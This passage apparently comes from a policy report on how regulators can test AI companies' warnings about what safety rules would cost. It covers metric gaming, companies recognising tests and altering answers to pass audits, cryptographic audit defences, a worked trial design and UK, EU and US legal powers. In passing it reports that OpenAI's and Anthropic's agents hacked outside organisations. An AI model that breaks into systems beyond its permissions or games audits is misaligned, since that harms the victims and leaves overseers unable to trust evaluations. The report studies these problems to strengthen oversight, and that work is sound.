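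The choice of benchmark can have just as large an effect, as Fable 5's very different results on two tests showed. The regulator should draw tasks from real use and register several measures, though this only reduces manipulation. In one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, a lender could reverse the decision on 12.8% of credit applicants by switching to another model of nearly equal accuracy. Requiring the model to pass several measures reduced that to 9.3%.

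A regulator also needs to measure protection carefully. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) describes how a platform that knows the scoring rule can change captions or formatting to improve its safety score without reducing harm.

An average can hide a severe loss for a few people, so the plan should name the groups most at risk, set a minimum sample for each, and require the regulator to report how many users lose more than a certain amount. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how effects differ between groups or about performance in real use.

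A test can also be too short for companies to adapt, so the CMA suggested collecting results over several months to see whether the effect changed. If the loss is still shrinking when the test ends, the final figure probably overstates the lasting loss.

Companies can also retune a filter after the test, as Anthropic did several times with Fable for its own reasons. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of each model, so that a dispute concerns the version people used. A regulator can then repeat part of the test without notice and compare the results.

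A company may recognise the test and treat it differently from ordinary use. Reuters reported that Meta learned which words Japanese regulators were searching for in its public library of ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found. Meta replied that this was not misleading, because the ads also disappeared from its platforms. But the search results were no longer a fair sample of the ads that remained.

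*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a 400-question test comparing a system's approval rates for two equally large groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The paper proposes having the company answer a much larger set of questions, then using a cryptographic method to retrieve the answers to the real test without revealing to the company which ones they are. The company would then have to change many more answers to be confident of passing.

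The auditor can also include some questions whose true answers it already knows from using the product as an ordinary customer. If the company can't recognise these check questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k,

where the company changes m of n answers and the auditor includes k check questions. With 50 check questions among 400, the chance is 22% if the company changes two answers and 92% if it changes 20.

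### Objections to testing

Companies object that outside evaluators could expose trade secrets or carry them to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that evaluators should be free to publish their findings, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Proposed precautions include having company staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

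How much access a regulator needs depends on what it is measuring. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different resources. For estimating the difference between two averages, which is also what a tax is, asking more questions and using a larger analysis model helped much more than access to the audited model's internals. But when the task was to detect that a company had substituted a false answer, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Access to the model's internal numbers helped considerably. The models were very small, so these results are only a rough guide.

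A regulator could therefore let a company keep its model's internals private, provided the regulator can run the questions itself on a copy it has verified. Charnock and colleagues list other precautions from established industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the arrangements must also keep the evaluators' test questions secret.

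Secrecy can leave an investigation with very little independence. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Before testing a company's warning, the regulator and the company should agree that the company may redact technical details but not the size of the loss.

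Live tests also raise a question of consent, because some users get a worse product or less protection. The company can invite people to take part and randomise only those who accept. This gives a fair comparison among volunteers, but other users may react differently. Background tests change nothing for users but still use their conversations, so the analysis should run on the company's own systems, and only the totals should leave those systems.

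Switching off a safeguard against dangerous capabilities for live users is unacceptable. A small vetted team can instead measure over-refusal by sending only harmless requests to the unfiltered model in a closed environment. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could still use such a model to help with a cyberattack, so the company should log everything the team does.

Computing for many tests is cheap. Sending 94,000 requests to Fable 5.2, each with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer, would cost about $2,600 at list prices. A second training run and staff time cost more. The companies in the Chrome experiment told the CMA that testing was costly and time-consuming. Evaluators may also need more time than they usually get. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A regulator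 can start with internal documents and background tests, and reserve a long live test for claims that would decide whether a rule goes ahead.

### A worked protocol

In this invented example, a chatbot personalises its answers using everything a user has told it. A proposed rule would let it use only the last 30 days of conversations. The company warns that this will cut the chatbot's quality by a fifth.

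The regulator asks the company to define quality. They agree to measure it by the share of tasks the chatbot completes, as judged by people who don't know which version they are rating. That share is now about 70%. A fall of a fifth could mean 20 percentage points, leaving 50%, or 20% of the current level, leaving 56%. The company chooses the second meaning and claims in writing that six months after the limit begins, the chatbot will complete at most 56% of adult users' tasks, compared with 70% without the limit.

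Outside engineers then have two months to improve the company's 30-day version. The regulator freezes all the versions and registers a plan to assign volunteers' accounts at random to four groups. One group keeps the full history, one gets the company's 30-day version, one gets the improved version and one has no history. The storage system hides older conversations instead of deleting them, so users get them back after the test. To check that the limit works, testers plant invented personal details in test accounts and see whether the chatbot still mentions them after 30 days.

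The regulator wants to be able to detect a fall from 70% to 68%. The sample-size formula gives about 8,400 conversations per group, each from a different user. Raters judge that many in the first month and again in the sixth. They also judge extra conversations from people working on long projects, whom the company expects to suffer most, until there are 2,000 from these users in each group. The regulator gives the extra conversations less weight in the overall average, so that these users count in proportion to their share of all users.

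Under the registered decision rule, the claim fails if the whole 95% interval for the improved version is below a 20% loss, and holds if the whole interval is at or above it. Anything else is inconclusive. The results are as follows:

| Version | Tasks completed, month 1 | Tasks completed, month 6 | Loss in month 6 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0% | 70.0% | – |
| 30 days, company's version | 59.5% | 61.0% | 13% (11–15%) |
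| 30 days, improved version | 64.0% | 66.5% | 5% (3–7%) |
| No history | 55.5% | 56.0% | 20% (18–22%) |

The company's claim is wrong for the average user. Its figure is accurate for a chatbot with no history, but the rule does not require removing the history. More than half of the loss in the company's own 30-day version came from engineering that outsiders could improve in two months.

People working on long projects, who make up 8% of users, lose 18% even with the improved version, while everyone else loses about 4%. The interval around the 18% figure is 14–22%, so the company may be right about these users. The regulator publishes all these figures and could let long-project users choose to have their conversations kept longer.

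## Legal powers to order or run a test

A regulator can follow this procedure only if the company cooperates, voluntarily or because the law requires it to. Most authorities that supervise technology companies can demand documents, and some can examine a company's data or models themselves. The UK's CMA can also order a company to run an experiment. How useful such a power is for checking a company's warning about costs depends on whether outsiders can run the test, whether the authority must first suspect a breach, and whether it can publish the result.

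### Ordering an experiment in the UK

Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since January 2025, lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demand information from any person by written notice. The notice can require a firm to "vary their usual conduct" for some or all users, or to "perform a specified demonstration or test". The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* gives field trials of algorithms as an example. The CMA can also demand estimates and forecasts, so it could compare a company's public warning with its staff's internal predictions.

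The information must be relevant to the CMA's work on digital markets. That work centres on companies with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* covers the first, Google in search and Google and Apple in mobile platforms. The CMA can also send notices to other firms, such as competitors and customers. It could in principle order OpenAI to run a test relevant to competition in search, but not one relevant only to ChatGPT's safety.

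The CMA can use section 69 without suspecting a breach. The section also applies when the CMA is "deciding whether to exercise" its functions, for example when it is considering a new rule for Google. The power is therefore available when companies usually issue their warnings.

The CMA does not appear to have announced any use of its power to order a test, although it had imposed three sets of requirements on Google by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*. One requires Google to rank search results by objective criteria. Google warned that the proposed rule could discourage it from developing and launching improvements in the UK, and asked for an exemption of up to six months for new or improved features. In *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA granted the exemption only for new features and only from one part of the rule, and required Google to report how it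 uses the exemption.

This compromise left the size of the effect unmeasured. An ordered test might not have measured it either, because such a test would miss features that Google never builds. Google's reports may provide some evidence. If they show that Google rarely uses the exemption, the rule probably didn't threaten new features much.

Section 79 lets the CMA require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as a software engineer or an accounting firm. The power covers companies with strategic market status and those under investigation for a breach or for possible designation. The CMA can appoint the expert or approve one the company appoints, and it can make the company pay. The company must give the expert any help they reasonably need, including access to staff and equipment in the UK.

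A software engineer appointed as the expert from the start could make an ordered test more reliable by checking whether the company had built the constrained version properly. CMA officials have a right to watch a test only after the company has failed to comply with a notice or to assist an expert. However, the duty to assist the expert does not cover staff or equipment abroad, where an American company may keep most of its engineers.

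The results may also stay secret. The CMA says skilled persons' reports will typically not be public, and disclosing information it has obtained from a company is a crime unless a legal exception applies. The CMA can publish totals or ranges instead of confidential figures, so the public might learn that a loss was between 10% and 20%.

The CMA has a separate power to run "implementation trials" of market investigation remedies before imposing them, as Freshfields' *UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2025) describes. Market investigations are not limited to companies with strategic market status, so a trial could involve an AI developer, but the remedy would have to address a competition problem.

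### Platform laws in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large "gatekeepers", including Google, Apple and Meta. Under Article 21, the European Commission can demand access to their data, algorithms and information about testing, and ask for explanations. The article does not mention ordering a new test.

Under Article 9 of the Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to suspend an obligation if complying with it would endanger the economic viability of its EU business because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control. The gatekeeper has to demonstrate this, so the Commission can refuse a poorly supported request without disproving the claim.

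Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must give the Commission the data it needs to check compliance, and explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. Vetted researchers can also request data to study systemic risks and the effects of measures against those risks. The detailed rules for this access, which took effect in October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request.

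An economist could therefore reanalyse a platform's own experiment, such as one on a safety setting for teenagers, and would have to publish the findings free of charge. But researchers cannot change the platform to run their own experiment. The platform can also ask for a data request to be amended if it would expose trade secrets.

The Commission already uses this law to investigate generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after sexualised images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The investigation concerns a suspected breach, not a claim about what a safeguard would cost.

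### Evaluations under the AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office run its own tests on general-purpose models, either to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

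The AI Office could use its access under Article 92 to put thousands of questions to a model. But the article doesn't let the office require a company to train a second version without a safeguard, or to test a new safeguard on live users. It also doesn't specify whether access includes the baseline version with the filters switched off.

A warning about a proposed law would not fit either of the two purposes. A similar claim might fit if a company said it had left out a safeguard because the safeguard would ruin its model. The AI Office might then need a test to decide whether the company had complied with its existing duties.

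The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned security and monitoring of models in use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators.

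Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's powers. If they are right, a company might also use the exemption to withhold an unreleased version that lacks safeguards.

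The AI Office does not appear to have carried out an evaluation by early December 2026. In November, an open letter was still urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The letter also called for more capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

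### Claims about necessary data, and reports to the FTC

EU data protection authorities have less need for a power to order experiments, because companies bear the burden of proof. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it follows the law's principles, including data minimisation. If a company says its chatbot needs five years of conversations, the authority can ask for proof.

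Under Article 58, the authority can demand information, audit a company and access its data and equipment. It can also restrict or ban the processing. A company that risks losing the data has a strong reason to run a test like the one Biega and colleagues ran on film ratings, even without an order. These powers apply to personal data that a company uses or plans to use, so they wouldn't cover a general warning about a bill.

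In the United States, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to file reports or "answers in writing to specific questions", even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, asking among other things how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information.

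The FTC could use Section 6(b) orders to obtain the results of experiments a company has already run, but the section does not expressly let it order new ones. A company that has never tested its warning could truthfully answer that it has no results, which would still be worth knowing if the company had publicly predicted a large loss.

| Power | Can it order a new experiment? | Can outsiders run the test? | Does it cover warnings about proposed rules? | Can the results be published? |
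|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, section 69 | Yes | No, the company runs it | Yes, for the CMA's own digital markets rules | Mostly as totals or ranges |
| CMA, section 79 | No, it provides for expert reports | An outside expert can examine the evidence | Yes, for the same rules | Typically not |
| Digital Markets Act | Not expressly | The Commission can appoint experts to help it monitor compliance | Only for rules under this Act | Yes, in decisions that omit business secrets |
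| Digital Services Act | Not expressly | Researchers can analyse data but not change the product | Not directly | Researchers must publish their findings |
| AI Act, Article 92 | No, but the AI Office can test the model | Yes, if the Commission appoints them | No | No duty to publish, and trade secrets are protected |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Not expressly | The authority can carry out an audit | No, only claims about actual or planned data use | Depends on national law |
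| FTC, Section 6(b) | Not expressly | No | Yes | Yes, without confidential business information |

### What is missing for AI safety rules

None of these powers would let an authority order an experiment to check a company's warning about a proposed AI safety law. The CMA can order experiments, but only for its work on competition in digital markets. The AI Office works on safety, but it can only test models that companies have already built.

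A future AI law could close much of this gap by copying the wording of section 69. A safety regulator could then order a test while deciding, for example, how many harmful requests a filter must stop. Warnings about the law itself would still go untested, because the regulator would get this power only after the law passed. In the United States, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). That board would be an obvious body to hold this power.

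The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to models before and after release. Both institutes mainly look for dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, so their results give little evidence of how much worse the safeguards make the models for ordinary users. The institutes could measure that too when a developer gives them versions with and without safeguards.

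A company can refuse a voluntary test or allow too little time for it, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects the result to contradict its warning about costs. Companies are more likely to agree if the regulator could otherwise act against them. For instance, Google offered the commitments that led to the Chrome experiment while the CMA was investigating it.

### Whether the powers are too broad

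Amazon told the CMA that the regulator's powers to make firms change their conduct or perform tests were "unprecedented". In *DMCC Act*, the law firm Bristows warned that these tests could be onerous and that the CMA's draft guidance set no clear limits on them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

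The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected to a related part of the UK bill that lets the CMA impose requirements on a trial basis. In *Digital Overload* (2023), it argued that this invited "experimentation by the regulator", that a series of changing orders could disrupt a business, and that the CMA might justify badly designed rules by calling each one "only a trial". It also complained that courts would review whether the CMA had followed the correct procedures, but not whether its decision was right.

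Under its guidance, the CMA will consider how valuable the evidence would be, whether the firm can realistically carry out the test and whether the burden is proportionate before ordering a test. It also expects to discuss a draft order with the firm. These are real limits, but the CMA itself decides whether it has met them.

A better reply is that a test usually costs far less than the rule a company is warning about. Suppose a company earns £8 billion a year in the UK and warns that a rule would halve its revenue. If the warning is exactly right, a three-month test on 1% of its users would cost

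0.01 × 0.25 × £4 billion = £10 million

in lost revenue, compared with £4 billion a year under the rule. If the company has exaggerated, the test costs even less. Engineering time and customers who leave for good would add to the bill. But large technology companies already run many such tests, and Google told the CMA that experiments on live traffic are part of how it approves changes to search.

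The objection is more convincing for small companies. The test in the worked protocol needed about 8,400 users for each version, which is 0.01% of users for a service with 84 million but 17% for one with 50,000. A law that gave an AI safety regulator this power could apply it only to large developers, as California's SB 53 does with its main duties.
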